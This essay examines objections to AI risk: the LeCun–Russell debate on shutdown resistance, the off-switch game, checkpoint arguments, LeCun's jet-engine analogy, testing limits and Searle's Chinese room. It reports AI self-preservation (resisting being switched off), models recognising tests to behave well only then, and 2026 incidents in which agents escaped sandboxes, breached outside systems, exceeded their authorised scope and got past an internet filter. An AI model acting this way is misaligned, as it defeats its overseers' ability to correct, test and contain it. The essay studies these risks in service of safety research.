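- **Keeping its goal.** If someone edits the objective to include nurses, the program will buy fewer beds, so the edit counts as a loss by the objective it has now.

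The fourth is the most awkward for anyone who plans to correct mistakes as they appear. None of the four requires an instinct.

In a simple model, most goals favor staying on. Suppose a system can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one, so staying on is best for three quarters of goals. If the system could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, that would be best for 99% of goals. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". But developers don't pick goals at random, and real systems don't always choose the best action for their goals, so we can't infer from the theorem how likely any actual system is to resist being switched off.

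### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in the *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator" that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Humans evolved these drives, they wrote, because ancestors who didn't try to stay alive left fewer descendants. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they will have no such drives unless someone builds them in, and LeCun and Zador saw no reason to do so.

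LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others joined in. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the discussion.

Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, though the chance may be tiny. If the robot can first press a button that puts this person out of action, pressing it is part of the best plan for getting the coffee. The French blog Parlons Futur also reproduces the exchange, in which Russell stresses that the robot has no hatred and "no built-in survival instinct", and calls his point "a simple mathematical observation".

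Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it would press the button. It would do the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

The example refutes the claim that a machine can't resist being switched off unless someone gives it a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador may be entirely right about where human drives come from, but machines could act the same way for a different reason. (Whether a motive must be real to be dangerous is a separate question, which the philosopher John Searle has raised.)

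LeCun said he understood the argument, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible objectives. He gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can switch it off.
- Only very stupid people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards.
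- Competent designers would make sure they could add to the objective later, to prevent bad behaviour they had not foreseen.
- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The answer about delivered coffee is correct for a task that ends, but many of the most valuable tasks, such as running a power grid or managing a company's investments, never end. Physical attack should work against a kitchen robot but is less promising against software that can run on thousands of computers in several countries. The guard machine might well be useful, but its designers would have to get its objective right too, and an error there could be as bad as the original one.

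LeCun's strongest answer is about safeguards. In another Facebook post, which Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that people would have to be both "extremely talented engineers" and "extremely stupid and careless engineers" to end up with such a robot. A safeguard is easy to add in Russell's example. Suppose the designers subtract 0.05 from the reward if the robot presses the button. Pressing it is then worth 0.95 and leaving the person alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves the person alone.

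This penalty covers only the button. The robot might also lock the kitchen door so the person can't reach the switch, and the designers would need another penalty for that. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares such gaps to loopholes in tax law, and expects a machine more intelligent than its designers to be better at finding them than any tax lawyer.

LeCun's plan to add to the objective later has a similar weakness. It works if the machine accepts the change, but the change may make things worse as measured by the machine's existing objective. Designers therefore need to make the machine accept correction before they know what needs correcting. This may be possible, but LeCun's answer depends on their having already done it.

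By this point the argument had moved from instincts to safeguards. Both sides accepted that a very capable machine with a bad objective and no safeguards would be dangerous. LeCun thought any competent engineer would include adequate safeguards, while Russell thought nobody yet knew how to write them. Russell's view implies that people should do the research. Even if LeCun is right, someone still has to design the safeguards, although this may be ordinary work that needs no special field.

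Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the discussion might confuse newcomers. In his view, nobody realised that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best way to achieve the kinds of objective a system might have, or that a system will learn to seek power. This is a fair criticism. Russell's robot proves that an objective as harmless as fetching coffee can lead to resistance, but one invented example can't show how often this would happen. LeCun's safeguards show that resistance is avoidable in some cases, but they don't show that it is rare.

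The debate also took place before most people had used a large language model. These models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive, including many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. They could pick up something like a survival drive by imitation, even if nobody builds it in and it serves no other goal. In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, but they disagree about whether this shows a drive for self-preservation or only confusion about which instructions took priority.

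### The off-switch game

It may be possible to build a machine that benefits from leaving its off switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell examined this in "The Off-Switch Game", which they presented at a conference in 2017. The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot tries to do what is best for the human, but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

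1. It can act straight away.
2. It can switch itself off.
3. It can defer, which means telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. The human then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to book a trip for the human. It assigns a 60% chance to the human loving the trip, which would make booking worth +10, and a 40% chance to the human hating it, which would make booking worth −20.

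If the robot books the trip straight away, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a human who judges well, the human has a 60% chance of approving the trip, worth +10, and a 40% chance of switching the robot off, worth 0. The expected value of deferring is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is clearly best, because the human has information that the robot lacks, and the robot can benefit from it only if it leaves the off switch working. So a machine may have a reason to let people switch it off even without a rule that says it must.

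Now suppose the robot is certain that the trip is worth +10. Acting is worth 10, and so is deferring, because the robot expects the human to approve. It gains nothing by deferring, and if waiting has any downside, even a few seconds' delay, it does better to book the trip at once. This is harmless if the robot is right, but if it is wrong, the human gets a trip worth −20 and never has a chance to stop it. Russell's coffee robot has the same problem, since it is certain that coffee is the only thing that matters.

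Humans also make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether the trip is good or bad. The robot that is 60% sure then gets an average of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2 from deferring. The table compares this with the results for more confident robots. In each case, the best option depends on how reliable the human is.

| Chance the robot gives to the trip being good | Act | Switch itself off | Defer, human always right | Defer, human wrong 1 time in 5 |
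|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The robot that is 60% sure still does best by deferring, but the one that is 95% sure does better to ignore this human, though it would defer to a perfect one. Ignoring the human is sometimes reasonable, since people wouldn't want a self-driving car to hand control to a toddler. But a robot that underestimates the human, or is too sure of itself, will ignore someone who is right.

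The game also makes Wiener's worry about speed more precise, because it shows that the switch's usefulness depends on how well informed the human is. If a machine works too fast for people to follow, their decisions about stopping it may be little better than chance. With a human who is wrong half the time, deferring is worth −1 to the robot that is 60% sure, so it would do better to switch itself off. Deferring is the best option in this example only if the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

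Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues concluded that designers should make machines uncertain about their objectives. This is an advance on telling engineers to add safeguards, because it identifies a property that gives a machine a reason to accept correction. But Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that the result depends on the robot having a reasonable idea of what the human might want. If a programming error makes it rule out the human's true goals from the start, it may ignore an order to stop. The robot will also become less uncertain as it learns more about the human, so it will have less reason to defer, which is fine only if it has learned the right things.

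Developers also don't build today's language models as players in this game. A model has no explicit list of things people might value, with a probability for each, so nobody can directly set its uncertainty to 40%. The game describes a worthwhile goal, but how to achieve it in a large neural network is an open research problem.

### Many chances to intervene

In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. They don't have to believe that the switch itself is perfect. They may think that a dangerous system would have to get past so many obstacles that people would surely stop it at one of them. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and give three examples:

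- The psychologist Steven Pinker imagines an all-powerful, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" and says that the way to deal with it is simple: "don't build one."
- Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and computer chips, and would therefore want to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which is still a long way off.
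- In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI system was causing their extinction and turn the computers off. By 2023 he too was warning of an existential risk from AI, although he was mainly worried about people misusing it.

The argument is that people can prevent the catastrophe because a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and they could intervene at each one. People could refuse to build it, keep control of its resources, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, and switch it off if it became a threat.

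Using several checkpoints is attractive because, if failures are independent, people are unlikely to fail at all of them. If people have a 20% chance of failing to stop the system at each of five checkpoints, the chance that they fail at all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But the failures may have a common cause. If people fail because the system has convinced them that it is harmless, they will have no reason to stop it at any checkpoint. The chance that they fail at all five could then be close to 20%, and adding checkpoints would hardly help.

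Swoboda and colleagues think common failures are likely once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on the financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before people tried to shut it down. It might also become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster. Wiener similarly wrote that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that a clever Greek philosopher must often have controlled the less intelligent Roman who owned him.

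This reply is convincing about a true superintelligence, but much of its force comes from defining the system as able to outwit everyone, which easily implies that nobody can stop it. A system that is only somewhat better than people at a few things might fail to copy itself, or leave traces that a bank's security staff would notice. The checkpoints are real protection against such systems, and it makes sense to add more.

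Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising to have a checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to, and both are hard. New models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading AI companies joined. By 2026 many of their employees were asking for ways to slow development down, so agreement may now be less far-fetched, though creating those ways is harder than asking for them.

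Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that safety research is unnecessary. Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer is good, but no company will describe its product as one. To follow the advice, people need tests that can tell a dangerous system from a safe one before they switch it on.

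## Ordinary engineering will take care of it: Yann LeCun's comparison with jet engines

In his argument with Russell, LeCun trusted competent engineers to add adequate safeguards. He reasons that engineers made jet aircraft extremely safe without any special theory of safety, and expects them to do the same for AI. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed also expected normal development to solve the problem.

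LeCun gave the fullest version of the argument on 7 March 2024, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that jet engines run at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a time, yet people can fly halfway around the world on a plane with only two of them. Engineers made this possible by refining the design over decades, not by inventing a general principle of turbojet safety. LeCun added that engine makers such as General Electric have no separate group for safety, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". In his view, AI needs no special safety provisions either, only better systems.

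LeCun has also used the comparison against people who call the problem urgent. Jan Leike had helped lead a team at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he warned that this work was urgent. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for anything cleverer than a cat, and that this had to come first (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). He compared Leike's warning to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at near the speed of sound (Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces the post).

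LeCun had already told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, according to a repost by Today in the Markets. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that in the same interview he accused companies asking for regulation of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety".

LeCun partly repeats Ng's argument that it is too early. He adds that safety needs no research of its own, because it comes with making a product that works.

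### Why he may be right

Companies do want products that work. LeCun told Fridman that big companies are very careful because they don't want to hurt anyone and they fear lawsuits, congressional investigations and lost business. If an airline's chatbot promises refunds that don't exist, the airline loses money until someone fixes the chatbot.

Most technologies have also become safer with use. In the early 1920s about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and now the figure is a little over one. Making AI systems more useful has sometimes made them safer too. Training on people's preferences, for example, also made OpenAI's models less likely to produce harmful text. (Leike was one of the safety researchers who developed that method, however.)

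LeCun doesn't claim the work will be easy. He doesn't expect a mathematical proof that a system is safe, and he thinks engineers will sometimes get the safeguards wrong and then correct them. He rejects the idea that one slight mistake would kill everyone. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he says it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board.

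LeCun has in mind a design in which people would wire objectives into an AI system so that, by construction, it could not produce any output that violates them. He thinks choosing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But working out how to build such a system, and which objectives to give it, is AI safety research. If LeCun prefers to call it engineering, that part of the dispute is only about a word. Someone still has to do the work, including any part of it that doesn't help sell the product.

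LeCun's design also differs from the systems that companies now sell. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reports that LeCun agreed that large language models are unsafe, but said that they were "not the future" and that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Three years later, the leading companies still rely on them. Even if his design turns out to be much easier to control, engineers have to make current systems safe in the meantime.

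### How aviation became safe

LeCun and Elon Musk argued about the history of flying in April 2023. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk draws startling parallel between AI and airplane crashes*, Musk wrote that planes crashed frequently until the Federal Aviation Administration stopped manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners. LeCun replied that this took 50 years.

Governments began studying and regulating aviation long before the FAA was created in 1958, 55 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The United States founded an aeronautics research agency in 1915. In 1926, one year after the date in LeCun's comparison, Congress put the government in charge of certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents. The people who studied and regulated propeller planes were building the institutions that jets would later need, even though nobody was regulating transatlantic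 jets yet.

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean. Its airline stopped flying Comets, and engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing why it had broken up. Flights resumed in March, and 16 days later another Comet broke up.

Researchers at a government research establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. After about 3,000 flights, real and simulated, the cabin tore open. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow under repeated loads.

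In the manufacturer's fatigue tests, a section of cabin had survived more than 15,000 simulated flights, while the two aircraft that broke up had made only about 1,290 and 900. But engineers had earlier pumped the test section up to twice the normal pressure, which made its metal more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

The Comet supports much of what LeCun says. Engineers built a new machine, it failed, they found out why, and later jets were safer. But they had help finding the cause from researchers whose job was to study aircraft rather than sell them. Some of the knowledge was also much older than the jet engine. The German engineer August Wöhler began studying fatigue in railway axles in the 1850s.

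LeCun's example of a plane with two engines has a similar history. For decades American rules kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, but only for airlines whose engines were reliable enough. For 180 minutes, the target was no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of running. Progress was gradual, as LeCun describes, and at each stage a regulator decided whether the evidence was good enough to go further.

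Whether or not he is right about General Electric, other manufacturers have found that they need a separate safety group. Boeing created one in 2019, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to prevent the crashes, which cost it billions of dollars.

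Bengio gives other examples of companies whose profits conflicted with safety, such as fossil fuel producers and the makers of the drug thalidomide. The problem is worst when the harm falls on people who are not customers. An airline with frequent fatal crashes will soon lose its customers, but an oil company can keep selling oil while the climate damage falls mostly on others.

*TIME* attached an editor's note to LeCun's remarks on aviation, saying that the process of trial and error cost thousands of passengers their lives.

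### When trial and error works

Engineers can learn from failures if they notice them, if enough people and equipment survive to try again, and if systems fail in tests the same way they would in use. Aviation usually meets all three conditions. A crash is hard to miss, investigators can study the wreckage, and other aircraft keep flying. The Comet airliner didn't meet the third condition, because its testing didn't resemble use closely enough.

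Thalidomide shows how long a failure can stay hidden. A German company began selling it in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and doctors did not connect it with birth defects until 1961, by which time it had harmed thousands of children. Some failures of AI systems are obvious within seconds, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, but a security hole in software that a model wrote for a bank could take years to discover.

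LeCun responds to the worry about survival by arguing that progress will be gradual. He told Fridman that engineers will first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and will learn to add safeguards as they make them smarter. This is a good answer if he is right about the pace, because engineers would then see small failures before big ones and learn what to fix.

But it also requires weak systems to fail in the same ways as strong ones. A garden gate may keep a toddler in for a year, but we can't tell from this whether he will stay once he can reach the latch. Similarly, an AI system that can't get around its safeguards may behave exactly like one that wouldn't even if it could. Bengio doubts that people will have many chances to correct a superintelligence that finds loopholes in its instructions.

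Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he once shared LeCun's view. Responding to the question of whether anyone could have worked out safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers, he argues that ChatGPT, with over 100 million users, is well past the Wright brothers' stage. This is true of today's models, but it doesn't show how much they have in common with a future superintelligence.

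### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose a company tests an AI system 3,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. How often might it still do so in use?

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in a single trial. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is about 5% if *pn* = 3. So if the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore say that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

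| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

After 3,000 clean trials, the system could therefore still fail up to 1,000 times in a million uses, though the real number may be much lower, or even zero. A thousand failures may be acceptable if each is a bad soup recipe, but not if each is an attack on a hospital's computers.

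The trials also have to be independent. If a company asks the same question in 3,000 slightly different ways, it learns much less than the table suggests.

The same calculation gives a more extreme result for aircraft. Regulators want any fault that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to fly one aircraft for 3 billion hours without such a fault, which would take more than 340,000 years.

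Instead, engineers use what they know about the parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Nobody can yet do a calculation like this for a large neural network, because nobody knows how to divide it into parts with known failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing alone can't show that ordinary software is this reliable either. Whether any amount of testing could in principle be enough for AI is a separate question. To get beyond the limits in the table, engineers need a better understanding of how the systems work, which part of AI safety research tries to provide.

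### When a system recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and reduced emissions while the test lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem, however many times it was done. Researchers discovered it by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them.

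Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

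Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials give any information about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. The upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, or up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, even a perfect record gives no information about its behaviour in those conditions.

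Engineers can watch the system in actual use, as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen did. This is sensible for failures that people can notice and survive. For other failures, researchers have to make tests that a model can't tell from real use, or work out what is happening inside the model. Neither task is part of ordinary product development, and a company could sell a popular chatbot without doing either.

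### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

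LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that their sandboxes (isolated test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI had made the same complaint that week.

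LeCun is probably right about the sandboxes. But Kahn reports that in 2023 he argued people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. By his own account, a leading company then built bad sandboxes. The Comet crashes were also preventable, but only once someone knew what to prevent. And nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so if they did what people asked, they did it in a harmful way that nobody wanted.

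The companies' response fits LeCun's view much better. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a technical report. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some tests and training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its work. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The companies acted voluntarily. They found faults and held back a product, as the engineering view predicts, and none of the incidents was anything like a catastrophe.

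The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that tests can still be useful when models may recognise them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may be misleading, but a bad one is even more worrying.

But Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the test. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The first repairs were also inadequate, and as with the Comet, engineers resumed work before they had fixed everything that mattered. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

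METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, also investigated the July attack alongside OpenAI and published reports on it. They had spent years studying how AI agents behave and how people can keep control of them, so they were ready when a company needed outside investigators. If everyone had taken LeCun's advice in 2024 and left safety to product engineers, it is not clear who could have done that job.

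LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger, but at a discussion in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he added a condition, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although in 2024 he had told Fridman that such models are not controllable. Aviation's standards for metal fatigue rest on what researchers learned from railway axles and a Comet airliner tested in a water tank. Someone still has to do the research that regulators would need to set proper standards for AI.

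## Machines understand nothing: John Searle's review of "Superintelligence", 2014

LeCun and Russell argued about whether a machine could have a reason to resist people. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought computers had no reasons or motives at all, because they don't believe or want anything. In his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that people therefore need not fear an uprising of superintelligent computers. His case draws on a thought experiment he published in 1980, which became one of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy.

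### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it would say no, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's programs could answer questions like this too. Some researchers concluded that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. Searle called this view strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

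To test strong AI, he imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English.
2. People outside pass him more Chinese symbols. He recognises them only by their shapes, and looks up which symbols to pass back.
3. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are questions and the symbols he returns are answers.
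4. The rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that his answers look just like a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

In a version Searle wrote for Scientific American in 1990, the people outside ask him what his favourite colour is. He passes out symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also very fond of green, without knowing that the conversation is about colours.

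Searle has everything that the program could give a computer. If following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, he argued, running it can't make a computer understand Chinese either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole puts this in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
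2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding in the inner sense. The room does understand Chinese in the behavioural sense, since it gives good answers to new questions.

Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including today's language models, even though nobody writes a rule book for them. A person with enough paper could do a language model's arithmetic by hand. If the model needs a trillion calculations for each word, and the person does one per second, the first word will take more than 31,000 years. Searle would say that this person still learns no Chinese. A critic could answer that nobody should trust their intuitions about such a strange situation.

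Searle argued that running a program isn't enough by itself to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. This conclusion is narrower than people often think. He considered human beings to be machines that think, and he accepted that an artificial brain might understand if it had the same causal powers as a real one, perhaps even if it were made of something else.

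### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its supporters agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols. They argue that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English even though no single brain cell does.

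Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle also thought his critics were assuming the point in dispute when they concluded from the good answers that something in the room must understand.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block argue that memorising the program might produce something like a second person in the same head. If someone asks in Chinese how tall you are or what you had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's, and his own memories and opinions play no part in producing them. So something else might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. But this shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding, not that there is any.

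Supporters of the robot reply concede more, accepting that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. But they suggest putting it inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see, walk and hammer nails. It could then connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers, as a child does.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes. He concluded that the robot has no beliefs or intentions and "is simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

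Philosophers still disagree about who won these exchanges. But both sides accept that the robot can hammer nails whether or not anything inside it understands what a nail is, and this is the most useful detail for AI safety.

### The argument of the review

Searle's review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied before that date, and Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes the central passages. Searle granted that for many purposes behaviour is enough. If a computer can fly a plane, he wrote, nobody need care whether it is conscious. But he thought that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence needs the malice to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." His argument runs like this:

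1. A computer that set out to destroy people from malice would need real motives.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore, no computer will set out to destroy people from malice.
5. Therefore, there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will rise up and kill people by themselves.

The words "by themselves" matter because Searle denied only that machines could decide to kill everyone in sight. He found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to do it.

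Searle also gave a new reason for thinking that nothing mental happens in a computer. He argued that when a person adds 2 and 2, the calculation is real whatever anyone else thinks, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical states that count as addition because people interpret them that way. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes this argument at length, but the blogger considered it a quibble about words. He wrote that it hardly matters what you call a machine that is arguing with you about whether it is intelligent.

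The philosopher McGinn (2014) wrote in to praise Searle's review as a model of public philosophy. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in The New York Review of Books.

The political theorist Peter Levine gives the most persuasive version of the argument in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. An animal's nervous system, he explains, processes information and also produces consciousness, along with feelings such as desire. People have built machines that process information extremely well, but have no idea how to build a conscious one. Levine concludes that a computer no more wants to rule us than a table does, and that it won't mind if we change its instructions to keep ourselves in charge. This helps explain why a computer could become much more capable without ever acquiring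 a will.

### What changes if Searle is right

The Chinese room doesn't establish that computers are not conscious. In another exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle said his result was only that running a program doesn't guarantee consciousness, not that "a computer can't be conscious". But suppose he is right about this too, and no computer will ever be conscious or want anything.

It then follows that no computer will kill anyone from malice, but not that computers won't kill people. To get from line 4 to line 5, Searle needs another premise, that a computer could kill people by itself only from malice, and this is false. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code. The software had no malice, but it very efficiently made millions of trades that its programmers had not intended.

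Chess shows the same thing without a fault in the program. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. If this person sat in Searle's room with instructions good enough to beat a grandmaster, they could look up a reply to each move slipped under the door and slip it back. The grandmaster would lose even though nobody in the room wanted to win or knew that there was a game.

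Searle applied his view to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of doing so. Even if he was right, Deep Blue still won. MIRI imagines a prisoner on a giant chessboard who will be crushed by a robotic knight if Deep Blue makes the right moves. The prisoner has good reason to care which moves Deep Blue makes, but none to care whether it literally plays chess.

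We can therefore distinguish real goals from as-if goals. A person who wants to win has a real goal. A system has an as-if goal if it reliably acts to bring about some result and changes its actions when something gets in the way, whether or not it wants anything. A chess program has the as-if goal of winning, since it finds another attack if you block the first.

Levine's point about instructions suggests a possible defence of Searle. If computers have only as-if goals, perhaps these come entirely from programmers, who can leave out the dangerous ones. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström answers this with another chess example. He describes how a modern program plays many fast games against itself and adjusts how it values positions according to what wins. It may come to value having both rooks on the same file in certain positions,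 and start moving them there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", after philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. The program moves its rooks the same way whether its desire is real or only as-if.

Häggström then asks why a superintelligent program with a harmless goal couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of people who stood in its way. Searle's argument doesn't rule this out. But the rook example shows only that a program can acquire as-if goals nobody gave it. Whether it would acquire a murderous one depends on its objective and its safeguards, which is what LeCun and Russell were arguing about.

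Searle can't easily reply that a machine without a mind would never be capable enough to be dangerous, because his Chinese room thought experiment works only if the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Häggström adds that Searle had accepted that a computer might, in principle, reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain, which includes everything a dangerous person does.

### What Bostrom, Russell and Hibbard said

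Bostrom had not claimed that a superintelligence would be conscious. MIRI points out that he calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee). In a footnote, he says that he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this seems irrelevant to the concerns of his book. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

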